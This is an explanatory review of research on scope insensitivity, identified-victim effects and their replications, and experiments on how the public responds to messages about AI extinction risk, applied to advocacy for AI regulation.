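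Carson blames the failures mainly on the surveys. People who answer a short telephone call or fill in a form at a mall may give the questions little thought. If the description is vague, they decide for themselves what they would be paying for. They may also doubt that a large programme will work. In a Kentucky survey, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they found the full plan implausible. In a second experiment by Exxon's researchers, people offered less to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small spills alone. But those who read about all spills were also told that the programme would prevent only 75% of the damage from large spills, compared with 90% for small ones.

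Critics can easily find a flaw in a survey after it gives an unwelcome result. Better evidence comes from a researcher who surveyed anglers about a programme to inform them of toxic chemicals in fish. In the pilot, respondents offered no more for a complete programme than for a partial one. After he rewrote the questionnaire to make it easier to understand, respondents offered more for the complete programme. This is not decisive, because a researcher who keeps revising a survey until it gives the desired result will sometimes succeed by luck.

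A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that people respond more to the effects of a larger change than to its size. Respondents valued the first two rises in the water level highly but a third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. By analogy, a speaker comparing two AI disasters may convey the difference better by describing what only the larger one would destroy, such as a working government or a food supply.

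### Passing a scope test and responding enough

A survey passes a scope test if offers rise with scale at all. Whether they rise enough is a separate question, usually called *adequacy*. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. When Carson removed the two largest answers, average offers rose from $54 for 2,000 birds to $62 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He also found a statistically significant increase in the full data, so he lists the study among those that pass. But with the two largest answers removed, the elasticity of offers with respect to the number of birds is only about 0.11.

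In 1994, a year after recommending scope tests, the US government's panel of experts on contingent valuation warned that a purely statistical test depends "foolishly" on sample size, according to *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020). With enough respondents, even a trivial increase is statistically significant. The panel wanted to know whether answers were implausibly unresponsive, but it did not specify how large a response would be plausible. Some economists have since proposed a minimum elasticity of 0.2 or 0.5, while others accept anything reliably above zero.

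Lopes and Kipperberg used a 2013 online survey of 1,400 Norwegians about the Lofoten islands in the Arctic. Each respondent read that a shipping accident would certainly cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the government took further precautions. The spill was small, medium, large or very large, and respondents read how many birds and seals it would kill and how many kilometres of coast it would soil, from 5 to 400. They then voted for or against a yearly tax of 100 to 2,500 kroner to prevent it.

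The researchers excluded about a quarter of the respondents, mainly because their reasons suggested that they were protesting or did not take the vote seriously. They also counted hesitant yes votes as no. The estimated average willingness to pay was 1,086 kroner for the small spill, 1,418 for the medium, 1,639 for the large and 1,869 for the very large. Only the difference between the smallest and the largest was statistically significant. Another standard way of estimating the averages showed a much smaller increase, from 1,141 kroner for the smallest spill to 1,327 for the largest.

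Lopes and Kipperberg calculate an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, which exceeds the 0.2 they consider adequate. But they use a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of its two end values and works badly for changes as large as this 80-fold one. If the largest spill had soiled 4,000 kilometres of coast instead of 400, and people had offered the same amounts, the formula would still have given 0.27. The power form used for the other surveys here gives ln(1,869/1,086) / ln(80), or about 0.12, which is below their standard.

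Their most useful finding for AI is that respondents seemed indifferent to the size of a spill partly because they doubted that the worst case would happen. The questionnaire presented every spill as certain, but respondents on average put the chance of the small spill at 54% and that of the very large one at 27%. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, estimated willingness to pay ranged from 1,020 kroner for the smallest spill to 2,394 for the largest, and the elasticity in the power form rose to about 0.19.

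| Survey | Increase in scale | Increase in average offer | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Atlanta malls | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Birds, spoken answers, two largest removed | 100 times | 64% | 0.11 |
| Norwegian oil spills | 80 times | 72% | 0.12 |
| Norwegian oil spills, adjusted for beliefs | 80 times | 135% | 0.19 |
| Western wilderness, by acreage | 10 times | 176% | 0.44 |

If the same range held for AI harms, people would offer between 1.1 and 7.6 times as much to prevent a disaster with a hundred times as many deaths. This is only an illustration, since the surveys are about birds and landscapes, and people may respond differently to human lives. Some of the weak response to scale may also be reasonable. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest, for example, that Norwegians see Lofoten as spoiled once any serious spill has reached it. The surveys do not support the claim that people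 ignore scale altogether, or that a speaker can rely on a bigger number to produce a proportionately bigger response.

Lopes and Kipperberg cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Ojea and Loureiro, which suggests that the amounts people offer to pay respond more to scale when researchers describe the change as an absolute quantity. This is a reason to state the number of people who would die rather than only a percentage of the population.

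### Paying to reduce AI risk

No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay, in money or taxes, to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Economists writing on the subject use "willingness to pay" to mean a calculated value, such as the $100,000 per person that Jones starts from. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an imaginary planner who acts for everyone's benefit would be willing to give up 70% or more of each year's consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

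Some polls come closer to measuring willingness to pay by asking whether people would accept a loss other than money. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered US voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. The answers can't be converted into dollars, and although the trade-off is real, the loss would fall on the country, so a respondent may not expect to feel any of it.

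A different survey design could produce a dollar figure. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared pairs of proposed AI regulations that differed in features such as their aim (safety or innovation) and scope (national or international). If such a survey includes a yearly tax as a feature, researchers can work out how much extra tax people will accept for a safer option. Respondents also see different levels of a feature side by side, which tends to make them more sensitive to scale. But Boyle's foreword cites evidence that this format may overstate what people would actually pay even more than contingent valuation does.

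A sound survey on AI risk would have to vary the number of deaths and the probability separately. One group might consider a programme that lowers the chance of a disaster killing 80 million people from 2% to 1%, and another a programme that does the same for a disaster killing 8 billion. Other groups would consider the same disasters with the chance lowered from 0.2% to 0.1%. Answers about the larger disaster would need careful interpretation, because it would kill nearly everyone, including the respondent, and people may pay to save themselves without caring how many others die. Small probabilities are also hard to convey. Carson notes that in some early surveys on food safety, answers varied little with the size of the risk reduction.

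The researchers would then need to ask respondents what they believed. Norwegians doubted the larger oil spills even though they knew that tankers leak, and doubts about an AI catastrophe are likely to be stronger. A low offer could mean that a person cares little about extinction, thinks it will not happen, or does not trust the programme to prevent it. Researchers cannot tell which of these is true from the amount alone, and each would need a different message.

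The method of payment needs as much care. In the Exxon-funded experiment on oil spills, 34% of people said yes when Desvousges and colleagues asked whether their household would pay $1,000 a year, but only 3% named a sum that high when asked for their own figure. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%. Asking about a compulsory tax that everyone would pay, and reminding respondents of other uses for the money, would make the question more realistic. Respondents should also have reason to think the government might act on their answers.

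Respondents would also need to know what else they were paying for. Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group about better equipment and staff for rescue operations and received an average offer of $123. Another group, which had already valued environmental services and disaster preparedness as a whole, offered $14 for the same improvements. Carson points out that economic theory predicts such a drop, because people who have already committed money to a wider programme have less left to spend and less need for one part of it. Respondents could likewise offer less to reduce AI risk if they had first paid to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, so a survey should ask the question both alone and as part of a list.

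Finally, the researchers could give half of each group the story of one victim and the other half only the numbers. That would show whether a story that makes people offer more to prevent a small disaster also makes them offer more to prevent a very large one.

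## Experiments on single identified victims, and attempts to repeat them

When Jessica McClure, a toddler in Texas, fell into a well in 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, mention her alongside a wounded Iraqi boy, for whom donors gave £275,000, and a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific, whose rescue attracted more than $48,000. People remember these cases because the appeals succeeded, and there is no record of the named children whom the public ignored, so finding out whether naming a victim makes people more generous takes an experiment.

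### The founding experiments

Donors who give to a named child may be responding to the face, age and story that usually come with the name. Small and Loewenstein (2003) removed all of these details in a laboratory experiment with 76 students, reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. Each student received $10 in tokens, then drew a card that determined whether they kept the money or handed it back. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Neither group ever learned who the partner was.

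Students who had already drawn a number gave an average of $3.42, while the others gave $2.12. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so the early draw increased how much people gave but not how many gave. The researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other, so the 76 decisions are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than 76 independent decisions would provide.

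Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families in need. Half of the people read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and half read that it would choose later, but nobody learned which family it was. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a barely statistically significant difference. If victims count as identified once it is settled who they are, even when donors don't know, then the victims of human extinction are already identified, since they would be everyone alive.

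In *The “identified victim” effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested whether identifying victims also increases giving to a group. Students in Israel read about one sick child or eight sick children who would die without an expensive drug. The sum needed was the same for one child as for eight. Some students also saw the children's names, ages and pictures. In one study, 112 students said they would give an average of 53 shekels for one identified child and 36 for one unidentified child. For the group of eight, identification seemed to lower the average, from 45 shekels to 30. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the identified victim effect is largely confined to single victims. They suggested distress as the reason, because people reported the most distress when reading about one identified child.

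Those averages are imprecise because each group had 30 people or fewer and the offers varied greatly. The gap of 17 shekels between the identified and the unidentified child is about as large as its standard error. The difference between the two patterns was still statistically significant (p = 0.009), presumably because Kogut and Ritov adjusted the figures to reduce the influence of a few very large offers.

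In the most famous of these experiments, Small and colleagues paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for a survey about technology, then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Half read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and saw her picture. The other half read statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

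### Teaching people about the bias

Small and colleagues tested whether people who learned of this inconsistency would correct it, and in which direction. Before the appeal, half of the participants read a short lesson on how people typically react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as an example.

| Appeal | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
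|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people give similar amounts to the two appeals, but only because they gave less to Rokia. The average gift across both appeals fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

One possible explanation is that readers took "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and tried to please the researchers. In a second study, 99 people read either the same lesson or a version with the wording reversed, which said that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and the average gift was between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group.

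Small and colleagues also tried subtler ways of making people think. In a study of 159 people, those who saw only Rokia gave $2.38 on average, those who saw only statistics gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. In the last study, 165 people first answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings. Those who considered their feelings and then read about Rokia gave $2.34 on average, while the other three groups averaged between $1.19 and $1.54. Asking people to consider their feelings did not increase donations among those who read the statistics.

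If these results are right, they count against Yudkowsky's advice to reason from the numbers, because people who take it might stop overspending to save one bird without spending any more to save a flock. The results would also suggest that a speaker who tells Adam Raine's story should not follow it with an estimate of how many people AI might kill.

Small and colleagues argue that Rokia arouses sympathy and that thinking suppresses it, but this explanation is less secure than their results. In the first study, people who read about her did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. A more basic problem is that a lesson can only remove the named girl's advantage if she has one, and most later researchers have not found one.

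### Publication bias and the average effect

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled the results of 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims and found an average correlation of r = .05, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). This correlation is equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gifts in the first Rokia study had a standard deviation of about $2, so an average effect would have been worth roughly 20 cents there, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found. The three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost none, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

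Even 20 cents may be an overestimate because of *publication bias*. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none, and this distorts the average most when studies are small. With 30 people in each group and gifts that vary as much as they did in the Rokia study, the two averages have to differ by about a dollar to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 20 cents, a study of that size can reach significance only by overestimating it about fivefold. When studies that reach significance are published and the others are not, even careful pooling of the published results gives an inflated average.

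Lee and Feeley plotted their results to look for this pattern and saw little cause for concern. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies more formally. They averaged the estimates from statistical models with different assumptions about whether the effect exists and whether significant results were more likely to be published, giving more weight to models that better predicted the published results. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the corrected correlation was .002, which would amount to less than a cent in the Rokia study. The results were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

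Maier and colleagues put the corrected correlation between 0 and .004. This range is narrow because the average gives heavy weight to models in which the effect is exactly zero, not because the effect has been measured that precisely. Lee and Feeley's 41 comparisons also cover very different appeals, with an average correlation of .10 for a single identified victim and a slightly negative one for identified groups. The overall average could therefore be near zero even if there is a real effect in the most favourable case, a photographed child in poverty. The best way to check is to repeat the experiments that used such a photograph.

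### Repeating the experiments

Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia study and found no identified victim effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, they estimated that identification explained 0% of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of 0.3%.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's study. They recruited 2,003 Americans online in 2019 and kept 1,835 after checking the quality of their answers. Participants imagined they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. About 930 of them were in the same four conditions as the students in the original study.

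| Children in need | Kogut and Ritov, average offer in shekels | Majumder and colleagues, average offer out of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| One, identified | 53 | $2.75 |
| One, unidentified | 36 | $2.85 |
| Eight, identified | 30 | $2.72 |
| Eight, unidentified | 45 | $2.70 |

Identifying the single child changed the average offer by between −0.23 and 0.13 standard deviations. This range excludes anything close to the original effect, which Majumder and colleagues put at 0.62, but it includes the effect of 0.1 that Lee and Feeley reported. An experiment would need about 3,100 people, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

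The remaining participants read about identified children described as American or Russian. They offered $2.94 for one American child and $2.58 for one Russian child, and the gap was wider for groups of eight. The victim's nationality affected these Americans' offers more than whether the victim was named.

Gilad Feldman worked on both replications, so they are not independent, but Hart, Lane and Chinn had already reached a similar result in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018). They pointed out that the two appeals in the Rokia study differed in much more than identification. The appeal for Rokia had a photograph, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned a child. The statistical appeal was a list of facts about whole populations, with no photograph and nothing about what a donation would do.

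Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans the same story about either Rokia or girls across Kenya, with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Neither the number of girls nor the picture significantly affected people's feelings or the amount they would donate. In another experiment, with 924 people, an appeal for poor mothers described one woman, five women, millions of women, or one woman along with the figure for millions. The averages did not differ significantly, so adding the statistics did not reduce generosity as it had in the original Rokia study.

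One reading is that people in the original study responded more to the appeal's explanation of what their money would do than to Rokia's name. Hart and colleagues did not test this directly, because they included that explanation in both versions.

### Can the original findings be defended?

In most of these failed replications, participants did not give real money on the spot. Majumder and colleagues asked about an imaginary $5, and Hart and colleagues asked people how much they would donate from a $50 prize if they won it. People who spend nothing might say they would give generously to everyone, which would hide any preference for the identified child.

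This objection is reasonable for the comparison with the Rokia study, where people gave away cash. It is weaker for Kogut and Ritov, because the study that Majumder and colleagues repeated had also used hypothetical offers. Some studies with real money have also failed to find the effect. For example, Hart and colleagues cite a trial by Lesner and Rasmussen in which a fundraising letter about an identifiable victim did no better than one with statistics.

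The most careful test with real donations is *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether people help an identified child out of concern or to avoid guilt. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before the researchers had any results, so publication bias could not affect it. In two online experiments with 3,671 people in total, each participant could take 60 pence and leave a child in poverty with 10 pence, or take 50 pence and give the child 50.

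In the first experiment, as in the Pittsburgh letters, the researchers had either already picked the child or would do so later. When the child had already been picked, 93% of people chose the generous option, compared with 92% when the child had not. In the other experiment, 91% of people who saw the child's name, age and photograph chose the generous option, compared with 93% of those who did not see them.

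To separate concern from guilt, Vu and colleagues hid the child's payment from other participants, who could reveal it at no cost. For half of them, the option that paid them more was also better for the child, so anyone who did not look had an excuse to take the 60 pence. More than half did not look. When the option that paid more was worse for the child, the share of generous choices fell to roughly 60%, which suggests that many people who give when they know the consequences would rather not know. Among those who saw the photograph, 52% left the child's payment hidden, compared with 57% of those who saw no photograph. If a photograph works by making people feel guilty, the first figure should be higher. But the photograph had not increased giving, so the experiment could not show why a photograph might do so.

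Vu and colleagues suspect that they found no effect because almost everyone was already generous. If identification had worked as well as in the earlier studies they reviewed, the share of generous participants in the second experiment would have risen only from 93% to about 97%. This high starting point weakens the experiment, but it doesn't fully explain the result. When the child's payment was hidden, there was plenty of room for an increase, yet 64% of those who saw the photograph were generous, compared with 66% of those who did not.

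Other objections concern the participants and the materials. People who answer surveys online may be more distracted than students an experimenter approaches in person. Majumder and colleagues slightly blurred the children's pictures and capped offers at $5, and concede that the cap may have hidden some differences. But the online participants were attentive enough to reproduce the result about the water plane and the refugee camps.

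The effect may also have been real in 2005 and worn off since. Hart and colleagues write that this research encouraged charities to build their appeals around individual stories, and donors who have seen hundreds of them may have stopped responding. If so, someone who wants to use the effect now still can't rely on it.

### One child, two children, eight children

Related experiments on *compassion fade* test whether people give less as the number of victims grows, even when they see every victim's face. Compassion fade is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity, and the theory of psychic numbing is consistent with either.

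In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked Swedish students about donating to Rokia, to a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or to both. When the money was imaginary, 208 students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. When 168 others could give from 70 kronor they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. This second difference was much smaller, and it was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that two children will not receive more. If that pattern is general, hypothetical questions exaggerate the appeal of a single victim, and the replications' use of imaginary money does not explain why they failed.

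A 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues combined 41 studies and found that people were less willing to help larger groups. People expected to feel less good about helping a large group and thought their help would achieve less. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, points out that Butts and colleagues left out studies in which people saw several appeals together. Those studies often find that willingness to help doesn't fall as the group grows, or that it rises. In one, people who compared saving 100 polar bears with saving 200 would give twice as much to save 200, but those who saw only one option gave the same for either number.

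Meier tested this outside the laboratory with more than 60,000 campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals on one screen. Among campaigns with similar descriptions, those that showed more people in their main picture raised at least as much money as those that showed fewer, and in some analyses more. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because campaigns that show more people may also have more friends to ask for donations.

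Recent experiments in which people see one appeal at a time do not consistently show compassion fading as the number of victims grows, either. Majumder and colleagues list one in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and another in which three adults received more help than a single adult. Some of the weak and null results come from researchers who had reported the original effects, including Västfjäll, so it is hard to attribute them to hostile or careless replicators.

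### What a speaker can still assume about one victim

A story about one victim probably has little or no advantage over a comparable description of many when people give both the same attention. These experiments also give no strong reason to avoid stories. The finding that people are insensitive to the number of victims has held up better. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, people gave no more money for eight dying children than for one, though the $5 limit may be partly responsible. A speaker who replaces a death toll with a single death may therefore lose nothing, but is unlikely to gain much.

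However, appeals may not get equal attention outside an experiment. The researchers paid people to take part and gave them the appeal to read, whereas a campaigner has to get a story into the news before anyone can respond to it. A named victim may help with that, since reporters can interview the family. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the press covered Raine's death, which is consistent with this idea but is only one case. Donation experiments cannot test it because they only measure how people respond once they have started reading.

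### From donations to laws

A person who gives $5 to Rokia expects the money to help her, but a law on chatbots cannot help Adam Raine and would instead protect people nobody can name yet. Sympathy for him does not show that similar deaths will follow or that the law would prevent them, so his story has to convince voters of both.

A single case can also lead people to look for the cause in the victim's choices. Someone who reads about one translator who lost her job to AI may wonder why she did not retrain, which is harder to ask about a whole profession. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics on poverty than after seeing the story of one poor person. In an earlier study, Hart found that readers supported climate policies more when a news story concerned many polar bears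 instead of one. The number of bears did not affect what readers were willing to do themselves, such as fitting efficient light bulbs.

These results would reverse the usual advice for anyone trying to get a law passed, but they have not held up well either. In the experiment on poor mothers, Hart and colleagues also asked about bills to fund food, shelter and job training. Support for the bills was about the same whether people had read about one woman or millions.

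People did, however, support the bills much more when the mothers were American than when they were Kenyan, although the amount they would donate hardly differed. The comparison is imperfect because the bills for American and Kenyan mothers proposed different policies. Even so, the result is a reason for anyone studying which stories build support for AI laws to measure that support directly instead of inferring it from charitable donations.

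## Experiments on messages about AI risk and extinction

Donation experiments cannot show how people respond when the possible victims are everyone alive. Other researchers have studied this by giving people a text about extinction or AI, then asking what they believe, how they rank the problem or which policies they support.

### Counting the dead or the lost future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was larger than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild whereas extinction would end the human future. He expected most people to disagree.

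Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States which step is larger, the one from no catastrophe to a catastrophe that kills 80% of people or the one from 80% to 100%. Most people chose the first step, as would someone who only counts deaths, since it accounts for four-fifths of them. In other groups, which were given altered versions of the question, more people found extinction *uniquely bad*, meaning that they judged the second step to be larger.

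| Version of the question | Britain, share finding extinction uniquely bad | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Only the American result for sterilisation could easily be due to chance. The shares leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order, who made up between 8% and 22% of each group. When they are included, the reminder still doubles the share, from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in the United States.

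Of these changes, only the reminder is purely a change of framing, because it leaves the facts the same. The zebra and sterilisation versions replace one harm with another, and the happy-future version adds a promise that no one can honestly make. Still, a sentence or two about what survivors could go on to do changed many people's views of extinction.

Schubert and colleagues also found that people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently judged extinction to be uniquely bad. A campaigner who says "extinction" may therefore mean mainly the loss of the future, while most of the audience thinks of the deaths. The campaigner's argument would then depend on an unstated premise. The experiment does not show whether stating it would make people do more about the risk, because the researchers only asked participants to compare the losses.

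### Important, but sixth on the list

People say that extinction matters a great deal when researchers ask about it alone. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, and the average answer was 6.0 out of 7. The same people leaned towards saying that preventing extinction deserves funding more than education or health care does.

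In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern from a 2022 survey of 185 Americans. Of these respondents, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risks should be society's very highest priority, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it. That is close to the amounts Jones calculated, although the researchers did not tell respondents what the world would have to give up. In 2024, they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

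Comparing extinction with other issues made it seem less urgent, but comparing a large disaster with a smaller one should make the larger one's size easier to see. Coleman and colleagues tried this in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely a disaster that would kill a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about a disaster that would kill all humans. The median answer to this second question was 20% among people who had not considered the city and 9.5% among those who had.

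Even the lower figure is far from proportional to the number of deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8,300 times as many people as the destruction of the city. Someone who cares only about expected deaths, and who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain, should give extinction the same priority once its probability reaches about 0.012%. The median answer after the comparison was almost 800 times that probability.

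More importantly for advocates, lowering the bar did not significantly change how people divided limited resources between extinction risks and five everyday issues. On a scale from −3 (favouring the everyday issue) to +3 (favouring extinction risks), the average was 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught some of their 568 participants to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size and to use the result to set priorities. Like the lesson about identified victims, this training did not make people more willing to help. Trained participants averaged −0.69 on the same scale, compared with −0.68 for those without training. The training did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from 12% to 5%.

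One explanation is that people's priorities are fairly fixed. Another, which Coleman and colleagues also consider, is that people want to relieve present suffering first, or doubt that anyone can identify measures that would work. The wording of the question may matter too. The untrained groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on average, a far larger gap than either intervention produced. Only the questionnaire with the higher average stated that extinction means killing the entire human population. But the two groups took part at different times and had answered different questions beforehand, so the wording may not be the reason for the gap.

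Coleman and colleagues published these results in 2026, but they ran both experiments in early 2023 and asked about extinction from any cause. The results show how hard it was to change people's priorities before most had heard much about AI risk.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction, which they consider speculative, draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this *distraction hypothesis* in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

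Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines described AI as an existential threat, another's described its immediate harms, and a third's described its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject. The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, another 4,800 Americans.

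The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which is proportionally smaller. That increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered, a few of which were bound to look significant by chance.

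In the first experiment, the same headlines raised people's ratings of immediate harms by 0.18 points out of five, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a drop. In the third, the ratings rose by 0.12 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

The second experiment is less reassuring. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that "capability" mixed up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so they asked about each separately on a ten-point scale. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a difference that just missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). They also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely, but that difference was much further from significance after the adjustment. Neither result recurred in the third and largest experiment, where both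 differences were small and positive. The second experiment's results are therefore probably noise, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, though extinction headlines narrowed the gap a little. Reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop caring about deepfakes, so advocates have one less reason to avoid the subject. This supports part of Soares's position, but it does not show that talk of extinction leads people to demand anything.

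A test of distraction is a poor guide to willingness to act because people can rate both dangers higher without choosing between them, while legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment about AI policies. The main text of their article reports none of those results and concentrates on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether people who read about extinction were more likely to sign.

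The hypothesis that extinction narratives distract institutions from other AI harms remains largely untested. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open how these narratives affect research funding and regulators' attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want AI governance to concentrate on accountability instead of artificial general intelligence. Testing whether they are right would take evidence on what officials stopped doing when extinction came onto their agenda, which a survey of the public cannot provide.

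The design could also help show whether headlines about immediate harms make readers take catastrophic risks more seriously. This question matters more to people who fear extinction, because such an effect would support the strategy of beginning with near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about immediate harms, but in the text they report effects only for the extinction headlines.

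### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

In a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared articles about AI risk with different emotional tones. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

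The fear article produced the largest increases in both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it as extremely low.

People who read any of the three articles were more in favour of a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves drugs, than people who read nothing. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Support rose with fear, but also with the belief that regulation would work and with how credible people found the article. People found the frightening article less credible. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information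 or discuss the subject with others.

Roniger acknowledges several weaknesses in the study, which was her first of this kind. She thinks she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. She used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article may have produced its effect. She also assigned people to articles, not to emotions. People who felt more afraid were more supportive of a pause, but those who already worried about AI may have been both easier to frighten and more willing to support a pause. The link between support and the belief that regulation would work has the same problem.

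Older and much larger research on fear appeals makes her main result more believable. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when the message also said that the recommended action was effective or that people could take it. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

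But many of those messages concerned health, where a frightened reader can book a vaccination, and there is no equivalent for a runaway AI system. Coleman and colleagues asked how much different actors could do about extinction risk if they wanted to. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave governments an average of 5.8 and individual citizens 3.0. People writing messages about AI therefore have to tell readers which law would reduce the danger and why a vote or letter would make that law more likely to pass. Roniger's results are relevant to the first of these, but no experiment described here varies what readers are told about their own influence.

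People can also fear a risk without supporting regulation of it. Republicans in Roniger's sample saw more risk from AI than others did but supported regulation less. A speaker may win little support from them by making the danger seem worse, and more by explaining why a particular rule would be acceptable.

### Changing the wording and changing the content

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to what people thought about its effects on society, losing control of it or who is responsible when it does harm. They were testing a worry many critics have, that saying AI "thinks" or "decides" exaggerates what it can do. Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read, for example,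 that nobody understands how the models "think", and half read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

Another 97 people read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the average view of AI's effect on society had changed as if it had not, which is strong evidence of a change but does not show how large it was. The evidence was inconclusive on whether people's views about humans losing control of AI had changed, although that question was closest to the articles' subject. The researchers asked different questions before and after the reading to avoid repetition, which may have obscured any change.

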